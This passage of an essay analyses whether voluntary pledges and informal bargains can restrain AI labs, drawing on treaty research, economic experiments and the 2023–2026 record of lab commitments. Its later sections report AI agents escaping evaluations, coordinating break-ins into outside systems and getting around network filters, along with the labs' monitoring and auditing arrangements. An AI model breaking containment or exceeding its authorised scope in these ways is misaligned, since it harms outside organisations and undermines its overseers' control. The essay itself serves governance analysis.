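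The timing of the effects is harder to interpret. Studies that measured change from signing found the largest effects. The effects were much smaller at ratification and absent when the treaty came into force, according to *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, Hoffman's own article for Democracy Without Borders. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that the social pressure of negotiating and signing may matter more than the legal obligation that follows. That would support Chwe's view of what a public ceremony can do. But a government might also change its policy first and sign afterwards, in which case signing would not have caused the change.

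This pattern also makes the result on enforcement harder to explain, because a treaty's penalties normally apply only once it is in force. Perhaps governments adjust early because they expect the penalties, or perhaps they accept penalties only in treaties they already take seriously. The review cannot show which explanation is right. If the second is, adding a penalty clause to an AI agreement that labs or states do not want to keep would achieve little.

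The reviewers also found signs that treaties negotiated in smaller forums had larger effects, perhaps because negotiators weaken the terms to satisfy larger groups. Large organizations, however, survive longer.

### Rules for replacing a ruler

Treaties still bind states after their leaders change, whereas many dictatorships depend entirely on one person. Meng's *Constraining Dictatorship* compares two African one-party states, Tanzania and Guinea. In Tanzania, leading party members regularly held the vice-presidency and the defence ministry, presidents seldom replaced the vice-president, and the constitution set out the succession. Its founding president, Julius Nyerere, handed over to a successor in 1985. In Guinea, Sékou Touré ruled with very few constraints, and soldiers seized power within days of his death in 1984.

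Meng's wider evidence covers 46 countries in sub-Saharan Africa between 1960 and 2010. Regimes with written succession rules and genuinely shared offices lasted longer, faced fewer coup attempts and were much more likely to change leaders peacefully. Term limits mattered much less. Meng (2021), in *Winning the Game of Thrones*, explains that a succession rule must make a coup less likely while the ruler is in office, so that he can leave power peacefully, and that the designated successor must be strong enough to take over. A rule that names the holder of a particular office can meet both requirements, because that person has a reason to wait and the others know whom to rally behind.

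No court enforced these succession rules against a president. Like the councils in Boix and Svolik's model, the rules depended on elites who could resist the ruler. The evidence therefore supports written succession rules backed by informal power-sharing.

Selection is a problem here too. In Meng's account, strong rulers, such as independence heroes or presidents with oil money, seldom accept limits, and weaker ones are more likely to. This may strengthen the result, since weak rulers should fall sooner, yet the regimes whose rulers accepted limits lasted longer. But a ruler is weak when the people around him are strong, and those people might have kept the regime going without a written rule. Labs may behave like these rulers, with those that most need limits being the least willing to accept them.

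### Companies that regulate themselves

None of these comparisons includes companies, which resemble AI labs more than presidents do. The best-known evidence on companies comes from the chemical industry. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the industry drew up safety and environmental codes called Responsible Care. The main American trade association required its members to adopt the codes, but the programme had no explicit penalties for a company that signed and changed nothing.

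King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members of the programme from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s, adjusting for plant size and type of business. Members reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox suggest that some companies used membership to benefit from the programme's good name without doing the work.

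The comparison is limited because companies chose whether to belong to the association, for reasons that are hard to measure. Companies outside it were also subject to environmental law, so the study does not compare self-regulation with no rules at all. King and Lenox could make the comparison only because a federal law required plants to report their emissions. AI labs face the same temptation to sign and do little, and if the labs alone decided what to publish, outsiders would find it much harder to notice.

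Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, asked when such promises change conduct. They studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had committed to look for their own violations and report them to the government. Plants were more likely to keep that commitment when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when the plants had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with poor compliance records were the least likely to follow through.

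Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can add to ordinary enforcement but cannot replace it. Inspectors do not choose plants at random, so some of the apparent benefit of close surveillance may come from the kinds of plant that regulators watch. But whatever the effect of inspections, the finding about poor compliers is a problem for any voluntary scheme, because those companies' promises matter most.

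## Laboratory experiments on agreements with and without enforcement

Laboratory experiments can avoid the selection problem that weakens comparisons of real treaties and companies, because researchers can choose which groups have an enforcer. They can also pay participants according to how they play.

### Two games

Most of the relevant experiments use one of two games. In a *public-goods game*, five players might each receive 20 points and decide how many to put into a shared pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally, so a player gets back only 0.4 points for each point contributed. Each player ends up with 40 points if everyone contributes everything, and with 20 if nobody contributes. But if one player keeps all 20 while the other four contribute everything, that player ends up with 52 and the others with 32.

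In a *common-pool game*, the players share something they can use up, such as a fishery. Suppose five fishers have two boats each. If each sends out one boat, every boat catches 7 tonnes, and each additional boat lowers every boat's catch by 1 tonne. A fisher who alone sends out both boats gets 12 tonnes, while the others get 6. If everyone sends out both, each boat catches 2 tonnes and each fisher gets only 4. An AI lab that skips its safety tests is in the position of a fisher who sends out a second boat, because it gets all of the benefit while everyone bears the harm.

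The players normally know which round will be the last. The repeated-game argument for keeping a promise depends on future dealings, so if the players all care only about money, none of them should cooperate in that round. Expecting this, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first. They should not pay to punish a cheat either. When players cooperate anyway, they must have other motives, such as a wish to match other people's generosity or anger at those who exploit it.

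### Talk and penalties

Thomas Hobbes argued that people keep their agreements only when they fear a power over them. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested this with a common-pool game under three arrangements. In the first, the players could talk, either once or repeatedly, but could not penalize anyone. In the second, they could penalize one another but not talk. In the third, they talked once and could penalize one another in later rounds. No outsider enforced their agreements.

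Combining talk with penalties between players worked well, according to *State or Nature?* (Kamei, Putterman and Tyran, 2014). *Self-Organization for Collective Action* (Markussen, Putterman and Tyran, 2011) cites the experiment as evidence that talking makes these penalties much more efficient. This is probably because penalties cost both sides something, and players who have agreed on what counts as overuse waste fewer of them. If so, AI labs that could retaliate against one another but had never agreed on what deserved retaliation would benefit much less from that power.

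### Choosing to live with penalties

People may not want to join a group that can punish them. In an experiment published in 2006, Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach had 84 people, in groups of 12, choose between two versions of a public-goods game in each of 30 rounds. Only one version let players spend a token to take three from another player, or give one away as a reward. Everyone could see the average earnings in each version.

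In the first round, only 37% chose the version with penalties. Over the first few rounds, its members earned less than the others, partly because punishing was expensive. By the last round, 93% had chosen it. They contributed 19.3 of their 20 tokens on average, compared with 3.2 in the version without penalties, and earned about a fifth more.

*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, by Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European cities. In five of the cities, the results met all the criteria the researchers had set in advance. In Oxford, only 64% chose penalties in the last round, and in Oxford and Warsaw the earnings advantage was too small to be statistically significant. The overall pattern is still unusually well supported for a laboratory finding.

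The experiment suggests that labs which resist penalties today might accept them after seeing what happens without them. But the players could learn slowly because a bad early round cost them only a few tokens. Leaving was also less attractive for them than it might be for a lab. Players who chose the version without penalties shared a pot only with others who had chosen it, so they lost access to the cooperators' contributions. A lab that leaves an agreement on restraint still benefits from whatever safety the remaining members provide.

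### Voting between peer punishment and an enforcer

The players in those experiments could not choose an outside enforcer. Markussen and colleagues added that option in an experiment with 335 people in Copenhagen, who played in fixed groups of five. In most sessions, the groups voted every four rounds between an informal and a formal arrangement. Under the informal one, any player could spend a point to make another player lose four. Under the formal one, a computer fined players for every point they kept, and each player paid a fixed charge every round for the scheme.

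In some sessions the fine was 0.8 for each point kept. This left a player with 0.2 from a kept point, less than the 0.4 from contributing it, so even a selfish player should contribute everything. Full cooperation raises each player's earnings from 20 to 40 points, leaving 32 even when the fixed charge is 8. In theory, groups should therefore vote for this scheme, but most voted for peer punishment instead.

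In the experiment by Kamei and colleagues, 375 American students played a similar game, but groups that voted for the formal scheme also set its terms. The scheme's popularity again depended heavily on the fixed charge.

| Fixed charge per player per round | Share of the possible gain from cooperation | Groups that preferred the formal scheme to peer punishment | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0% | 86% of all votes | Kamei and colleagues |
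| 2 points | 10% | 57% in the final vote | Markussen and colleagues, with the higher fine |
| 5 points | 25% | 28% of all votes | Kamei and colleagues |
| 8 points | 40% | about a third in the final vote | Markussen and colleagues, with the higher fine |

The costly enforcer was unpopular largely because people cooperated more than the theory predicts. In Copenhagen, players in groups without any penalties typically contributed about 11 of their 20 points and earned about 31 each. With the higher fine, they contributed about 19 and earned 39 before the fixed charge. The enforcer was worth about 8 points to each player rather than the 20 the theory predicts, so a charge of 8 used up the whole gain. Peer punishment often raised contributions about as much as the fine did, and players needed to use it less as the rounds went on.

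These results count against the view that an agreement without an outside enforcer must fail. They also suggest that the case for an AI regulator depends on how well labs would behave without one, as well as on the regulator's budget and the delays it would impose. The budget would probably be small compared with what labs spend, but the delays might not be small. The case for a regulator would be stronger if a single breach could do irreversible damage, because peer punishment works by making people regret having cheated, whereas a fine that is certain deters most of them from the first round. In the American experiment, players earned 31.1 points per round the first time their group used peer punishment and 36.6 the last time, and they needed the early rounds to reach the higher figure.

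### Rules that people chose for themselves

Peer punishment succeeded partly because groups had voted for it. In Copenhagen, the experimenters imposed it on six groups and compared them with four that had chosen it after the same sequence of earlier rules. The groups that had chosen it contributed 18.8 points on average and earned 35.6, while the others contributed 14.8 and earned 22.7. Kamei and colleagues found a similar difference, but it was only marginally significant, and more cooperative people had tended to choose peer punishment.

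Groups that had voted for a weak fine contributed 13.7 points on average, compared with 11.5 in groups that had the same fine imposed on them. The fine was 0.4 for each point kept, so a selfish player would still rather pay it than contribute. Markussen and colleagues suggest that voting for a weak fine signals an intention to cooperate. This would also explain how signing an agreement in public could change conduct before any penalty applied.

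But these votes bound everyone, including the players who lost. In the American experiment, about 13% of individual votes on whom to fine were for fining people who contributed to the pot. Only about 2% of group decisions fined contributors, because the majority outvoted those players. The majority also learned to set fines high enough to deter. A voluntary accord among labs can't overrule dissenters in this way, because a lab that dislikes the terms can refuse to sign.

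Someone also has to pay for the enforcer. In the formal schemes above, everyone paid once the group had voted. When experimenters let each player decide whether to pay into a fund for punishing free riders, the fund became established only if players who did not pay into it were punished too. If labs could choose whether to finance a joint inspection body, each would have the same reason to let the others pay.

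### Punishing the wrong people

Some players punish the highest contributors rather than cheats, perhaps to take revenge on whoever they think punished them earlier. In Copenhagen, people who had been punished despite contributing highly were more likely to vote for the formal scheme when the alternative was peer punishment. Markussen and colleagues compare these voters' reaction to John Locke's argument that people judge their own cases badly and should therefore leave punishment to a government.

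An independent judge can help even if others run the rest of the system. In an experiment by the economist Fehr and a co-author, punishment of cooperators almost disappeared when judges decided whom to punish. This supports Hadfield and Weingast's argument that parties who enforce their own agreement still benefit when someone else decides what counts as a breach.

Punishers also risk retaliation. Players in most of these experiments did not learn who had punished them, whereas a lab would usually know which rival had cut it off. Nikos Nikiforakis found in 2008 that when players knew who had punished them and could retaliate immediately, they punished free riders less, and contributions no longer rose. Kamei and colleagues also revealed who had punished whom, but found that peer punishment worked at least as well as before. They warn that the two designs differ, so it is still unclear whether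 retaliation would weaken a bargain that relies on one lab to call out another.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

In the games so far, each breach does a predictable amount of damage, but some disasters may begin only at a threshold. An invented example shows how this changes the incentives.

Suppose six labs can each hold back up to 10 units of progress, and each lab loses 1 for every unit it holds back. They avoid a disaster if they hold back at least 30 units in total. Otherwise, every lab loses another 20. If each lab plans to hold back 5 units, none has a reason to cheat, because a lab that held back only 4 would gain 1 and lose 20. This makes it a coordination problem rather than a prisoner's dilemma, though the labs still have to trust one another to do their share, because one lab holding back alone would achieve nothing.

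Now suppose that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 10 and 50 units. If the labs are holding back 30 in total, a lab that holds back one unit less raises the chance of disaster by only 1 in 40. The added risk lowers that lab's expected payoff by 0.5, which is less than the 1 it saves, so it cheats. The others reason the same way, so restraint collapses and the disaster happens, even though the added risk from each unit of cheating lowers the six labs' combined expected payoff by 3.

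Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be does not have this effect. If the threshold is known to be 30 and the loss is equally likely to be 10 or 30, a lab that cheats still expects to lose 20.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, set out a theory of collective action to avoid crossing a dangerous threshold and tested it in an experiment. When players knew where the threshold was, fear of crossing it made collective action almost certain, even if they did not know how much damage would follow, but cooperation broke down when the threshold's location was uncertain.

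The players' pledges also became unreliable when the threshold was uncertain. In this and later threshold experiments, players who knew the threshold mostly pledged what the group had proposed and then contributed what they had pledged. With an uncertain threshold, players pledged less than they had proposed and contributed less than they had pledged, although they were free to communicate their intentions and everyone stood to lose from a disaster.

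Whether uncertainty undermines restraint depends on how wide the range of possible thresholds is. In the invented example, restraint survives if the range is less than 20 units, because each unit of cheating then adds more expected loss than it saves. Barrett and Dannenberg's *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* reports a test of a similar dividing line. As they had predicted, collective action succeeded when uncertainty was small and failed when it was large, and behaviour changed sharply around the line.

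Nobody knows which AI capability would be dangerous enough to cause a disaster, or how close current models are to it. The labs know less than the six in the example, who know the odds. In experiments that hide the odds as well, cooperation suffers especially badly, although groups cope better when some players show early that they are willing to contribute and to share the burden fairly. An uncertain threshold may still be better than none, since people seem to contribute more when they know that one exists.

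For AI, this means that warnings about the severity of a disaster may do little to make labs keep a promise of restraint. Research could do more if it narrowed down closely enough where the danger begins. Labs and governments could also negotiate a limit, such as a cap on the computing power used to train a model, but a lab would know that slightly exceeding this limit was unlikely to cause a disaster by itself. EfD Initiative's *Climate negotiations relying on “dangerous” thresholds will not succeed* suggests that this is why climate negotiators wanted scientists, not politicians, to determine the 2°C target.

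If scientists cannot find the threshold, the parties need a penalty for cheating. In the example with the range of 40 units, a lab gains 0.5 from each unit of cheating, so a fine of more than 0.5 per unit would restore restraint if it were certain to be imposed. A credible threat by the other labs could do the same. The result therefore supports enforcement, either by an institution or by the other parties.

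Dannenberg acknowledges that real climate negotiations are more complex than the game but argues that the basic incentive problem is the same. AI adds a complication, because a lab that races may hope for a lasting lead, whereas no player in the game can gain anything by causing the disaster.

### Role-playing an AI race

Simulation games can include features that laboratory experiments leave out. In Intelligence Rising, a series of role-playing exercises, participants act as governments and AI companies competing to develop powerful AI, while facilitators decide the outcomes of their moves. Players can have unequal resources, keep secrets, form alliances or try to take over a rival. They can also pull ahead of their competitors, so the exercises can explore the commitment problem, which the public-goods games cannot.

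Such exercises are good at revealing options and misunderstandings. For example, a player might sign an agreement and discover two turns later that the others read it differently. The exercises are poor evidence of how often agreements would fail, because the facilitators' own views of the technology influence the outcome and each session plays out only one sequence of events. If expert players repeatedly abandoned restraint, this would mainly show what experts expect of one another.

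### What the laboratory leaves out

The players in Copenhagen earned about $33 on average, and those in the American experiment about $25, for a session of roughly two hours. A person may happily give up a few cents to punish a cheat, but a chief executive who did the equivalent would be spending investors' money, perhaps while a competitor gained customers. Informal enforcement in these games depended on the students' willingness to punish at a loss, which companies probably do not share.

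The results may not hold in other societies either. Research across countries has found large differences in how often people punish cooperators, and Markussen and colleagues expected Danes to be among the better performers. Lo Iacono and colleagues ran their experiments only in European laboratories and are reluctant to extend their findings to places with different cultural traditions. An agreement between American and Chinese labs would involve people from different cultural traditions.

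The players were also nearly equal, because everyone began each round with the same number of points and no one could use past winnings to escape punishment. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about what happens when one party is about to dominate.

Finally, the experimenters administered the rules, which made both arrangements look better than they would be in practice. The computer imposed every fine correctly, and nobody could use lobbying, bribes or lawsuits to avoid one. Players who punished one another could see exactly how much everyone had contributed, whereas AI labs would first have to find out who had skipped a test. Players could also take four points from someone else for every point they spent. In the main experiments on voting, nobody could leave the group.

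## The record of AI companies' voluntary commitments

The players in those voting experiments could not leave their group, but a lab can drop a pledge whenever it likes, or keep it in name and do less than it promised. Since 2023 the leading labs have made several voluntary commitments, meaning public promises that no law required at the time. Some make good tests because outsiders could see whether the lab did what it promised, while others were too vague, or concerned matters too private, for anyone outside the company to detect a breach.

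### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to test their models for dangerous abilities (red-teaming) and to tell governments and one another what they learned about risks. They also promised to protect their unreleased model weights, the numbers set during training. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the lab's safeguards. Other commitments covered labelling AI-generated content, public reporting and research on harm to society.

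The scope of the promises depended on when a company signed. The July text covered models more powerful than any yet released, so a lab that stayed slightly behind the leader could have released one model after another without the promises applying. The September text covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

The White House created no mechanism to monitor the commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to do so from the outside. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each worded with an excerpt from the original text. The commitment on model weights, for example, became three indicators: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, has a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to the staff who need it. A company scored 1 on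 an indicator if its own documents, published by the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise. The researchers did not count leaks or press reports.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six highest scorers, all with at least 60%, were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced models. Companies scored worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

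A company could score low without breaking any of its commitments. Only one of the eight was a promise to publish anything, and a lab might guard its model weights well but say little about how, since the details could help a thief. Some of the companies that scored 0 on weight security hardly developed models at all. But an outsider could not tell a lab with excellent secret security from one with none, so a breach would be hard to detect. High scores are also hard to interpret, because the largest labs may have done most of these things anyway, and a yes-or-no indicator gives a perfunctory effort the same credit as a thorough one. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report within about six months on what they did for each commitment, partly to show whether signing had changed anything.

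President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI after the change of government, but nobody cancelled the companies' voluntary commitments. The informal arrangement outlasted the formal one in this case, but this is weak evidence of durability, because there is little reason to cancel a promise that nobody checks.

### Safety plans after Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including some from China and the United Arab Emirates, promised to publish safety plans before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each plan was to state the level of risk the company would consider intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

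Anyone can see whether a company has published a plan. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, counted 12 companies with such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), so at least four of the signatories had still not produced one. The leading labs had less to do, since Anthropic had released its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and OpenAI also had a framework before Seoul. In a progress report for the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) described a team that forecasts catastrophic risks and an internal Safety Advisory Group that evaluates risk levels and the measures against them. The report shows that OpenAI had set up the right committees but gives little evidence of what they would do if a valuable model failed. Anthropic welcomed the companies' commitments at the time but argued that governments needed to enforce the transparency of the plans.

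The promise to stop was harder to check. It applied only if a lab concluded that it could not control a risk, and the lab itself set the threshold, ran the tests and could revise the plan.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it issued a third version of the policy without that commitment. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In the new policy, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

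This is the reasoning in the two-lab example, where a lab that shows restraint alone does worst. If Anthropic is right about its competitors, its original promise was never self-enforcing, and the company may simply have acknowledged that. A conditional promise can be more credible than an unconditional one, because rivals know they will lose the benefit of the lab's restraint if they race. But Anthropic's condition depends on its own judgment of how far ahead it is, which its rivals cannot check. The change is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise, which made no exception for a lab with close competitors.

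In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Mowshowitz relays complaints from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. Calvin objects to the removal of the pledge, to a second, weaker safety framework with no binding provisions on how Anthropic uses its models internally, and to the company's large spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded by listing steps that had lost the company money or favour, such as strict filters on biological questions, a refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies and a delay in releasing Claude Mythos. Mowshowitz accepts that the losses were real but thinks other considerations compelled the company to take several of these steps.

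Anthropic rewrote its promise in public, under the same chief executive, so the others knew at once and could not attribute the change to new leadership. But it had made the promise to the public at large, and no one in particular could hold it to the old terms. The new version replaced the promise to stop with published plans and regular risk reports, some of which METR has since reviewed. Outsiders therefore learn more about Anthropic's conduct than before, although the company has committed to less.

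### Restraint that nobody had promised

Only weeks later, Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview, the model whose delay Karpf compared with the Concert of Europe. No pledge or law required this. The company gave selected organisations access first and lost sales by delaying a general release, but it also avoided blame for any attacks that such a release would have made possible.

Anthropic's delay in releasing the model is better evidence that a lab can restrain itself than that informal bargains work. The delay was not an institution by Helmke and Levitsky's test, because Anthropic had no reason to expect its rivals to sanction it for releasing the model. The next lab with such a model could release it immediately without breaking any agreement.

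The staged release also did not address use inside the company, which endangered outsiders without a public release. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that a later Mythos model and two others had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April.

### Government testing before release

The labs' agreements to let governments test their models fall between private practice and regulation. OpenAI says that outside groups have evaluated early versions of its models since GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. For GPT-5, the company arranged tests of the model's ability to work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work and carry out cyberattacks. It also has testing partnerships with two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute. OpenAI says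 in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* that the two bodies' work, which included tests of safeguards against biological misuse, led to concrete improvements in its systems.

These agreements are easier to monitor than the 2023 commitments, because a government tester notices immediately if a lab refuses to hand over a model. The tester also brings expertise that the lab may lack. But the labs promised only to give access, not to follow the tester's advice. A tester who cannot delay a release has to persuade the company to fix a problem, which is easiest when the fix is quick and inexpensive. The broader testing scheme that Trump ordered in June 2026 is also voluntary.

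### The break-ins of 2026 and the pauses that followed

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that act on their own over many steps, broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR's August investigation found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models entered outside systems without permission, and that Meta has also disclosed an incident.

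In 2023 the signers agreed to test their models for cyber abilities and for the risk of a model escaping control. The break-ins happened during tests of that sort. The commitments did not require the labs to contain the model being tested, so the labs were arguably keeping their word when they caused the harm.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic then slowed some of their work. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, as it later described in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

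OpenAI began releasing its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, less than a week after it restarted the large run. On 20 September an agent in training got around a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that the company then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that the company had also dropped an October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

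A cancelled release is a considerable sacrifice for a company in a race, and it counts against the view that labs will never hold back when doing so puts them at a disadvantage. The pauses are weaker evidence for informal bargains, because each followed an accident at the company that paused. Neither lab paused in response to restraint by the other, and each decided for itself when it was safe to resume.

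### Two labs, one promise

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI and that the industry should slow down. He promised to embed independent evaluators in Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same pledge that day and said the evaluators would have "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

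Anthropic and OpenAI had made nearly the same promise at the same time, so outsiders could compare how each kept it. The negotiations were difficult at both companies. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that each had sought significant control over what the reviewers could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. The terms for METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's team at OpenAI show that the two companies interpreted similar wording differently.

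| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and approved employees |
| Conversations with other staff | METR has proposed that labs allow private interviews | Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation |
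| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question | OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo is allowed to say publicly when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the group's right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement.

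Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages, though employees do both every day. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet, that assessors could ask to speak to more people, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

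An earlier dispute had already raised doubts about the programme. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said publicly that they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one said former colleagues were now afraid to speak, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this account. Whoever is right, employees who have watched such a dispute may be slower to volunteer information to an assessor.

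Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the assessments as part of its duties under the White House Accord and did not mention the stronger promise of 12 September. The conclusion seems right about the access so far, though OpenAI and Anthropic differ less than the table suggests. METR can set its own priorities when it examines OpenAI's largest training run. At Anthropic, only METR has the highest of three levels of access, and an evaluator at the lowest level needs the company's approval to publish. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot of only six weeks, so OpenAI can soon widen the terms or let them lapse.

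The assessors' independence is also uncertain because the labs choose them. An assessor that wants to be invited back next year has a reason to be agreeable, like the corruptible judge in Milgrom and colleagues' model. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, which may help it refuse bad terms. Goodfire's findings, by contrast, are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work.

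### The White House Accord

When Trump and the six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, they turned parts of these separate promises into a common one. The signers were the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release. It ensures that they do not break into other systems.
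2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and sees that problems are put right.

The first layer fills a gap in the 2023 commitments, since it covers training and names the kind of break-in that had just occurred. The third is weaker than it looks because, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, the text provides for no common auditor or testing method. Each company can therefore pick its own examiner and agree with them on the examination. The Accord contains no penalty, and its signers said they were committed to the steps whether or not these became law.

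The heads of Microsoft, AMD and Palantir attended the White House meeting with Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, but none of them signed the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft, Amazon and Palantir had made the 2023 commitments.

The Accord had no dates until the signers met with administration officials on 3 December. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and announce a process for introducing the controls by the end of that month, which was also the deadline for hiring auditors. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that they also committed to minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. They only said they "will aim" to have the board committees, which are supposed to oversee everything else, review compliance by the end of January.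 Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) reports that the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum and that they stressed the need for standards for auditing their controls.

Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that missing a date carries no penalty. Dates still help, because on 1 January anyone will be able to ask each company who its auditor is. Anthropic and OpenAI had named evaluators before the meeting. Judging whether an auditor is any good will be much harder, and the chemical industry's experience with Responsible Care suggests that some signers may do the part outsiders can see and little else.

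### How much credit the pledges deserve

The companies' pledges took effect quickly. METR's staff were working inside Anthropic 33 days after Amodei's essay, while Congress was still considering the FRONTIER Act, which contains many of the same principles. Two companies could also try different terms at once and learn from the results, which a single statute would have made harder. In 2026 the labs also delayed one powerful model, cancelled the release of another and interrupted their training.

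But it is hard to show that the pledges caused this restraint. Anthropic had not promised to delay Mythos, and the pauses in training followed public embarrassment. A lab that had promised to pause withdrew the promise before anyone could hold the company to it. Five of the six companies that signed the Accord had also signed the 2023 commitments, which already included external red-teaming. If they had verifiably kept that promise, they would have had less need to promise outside evaluation again three years later.

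ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in the week of its November announcement, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, and says political pressure forced the company to act. Mowshowitz writes that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything. The lawsuit cannot explain the programme, because OpenAI had said in October that it was finalising the contracts. But the threat of legal action was present throughout these months, and a company may offer outsiders access partly to persuade officials that they need not compel it. If so, formal institutions strengthened the informal arrangement, as Short and Toffel found with American factories.

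A public promise can still give critics a standard to judge a company by. Without Altman's phrase about employees, the November programme might have looked generous, since OpenAI had never before let so many outsiders examine its training. Because of his words, everyone could judge what was missing by the same standard. Tomek Korbak, one of the dismissed employees, called the pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. He was partly wrong, because the company could not do it quietly. But it lost little by walking the pledge back, since no rival withdrew anything from OpenAI in response.

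### The seven conditions applied to the labs

The labs best meet the criterion of *few parties*. A handful of companies have most of the frontier capability, and most of them signed the Accord. But more than six parties could undo a bargain. Microsoft and Amazon have the money and the computing power to race, and Chinese labs have made no promise to Trump. A signer could cite any of them as a reason to leave, much as Anthropic cited its competitors.

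The signers also expect *continued dealings*. They have agreed to meet regularly, and the same companies have belonged to the Frontier Model Forum for years. It is less clear whether they need one another. A medieval merchant who lost his reputation lost his trading partners, but customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could keep buying from a lab even if its rivals shunned it. Nvidia is the main exception, because the labs depend on its chips.

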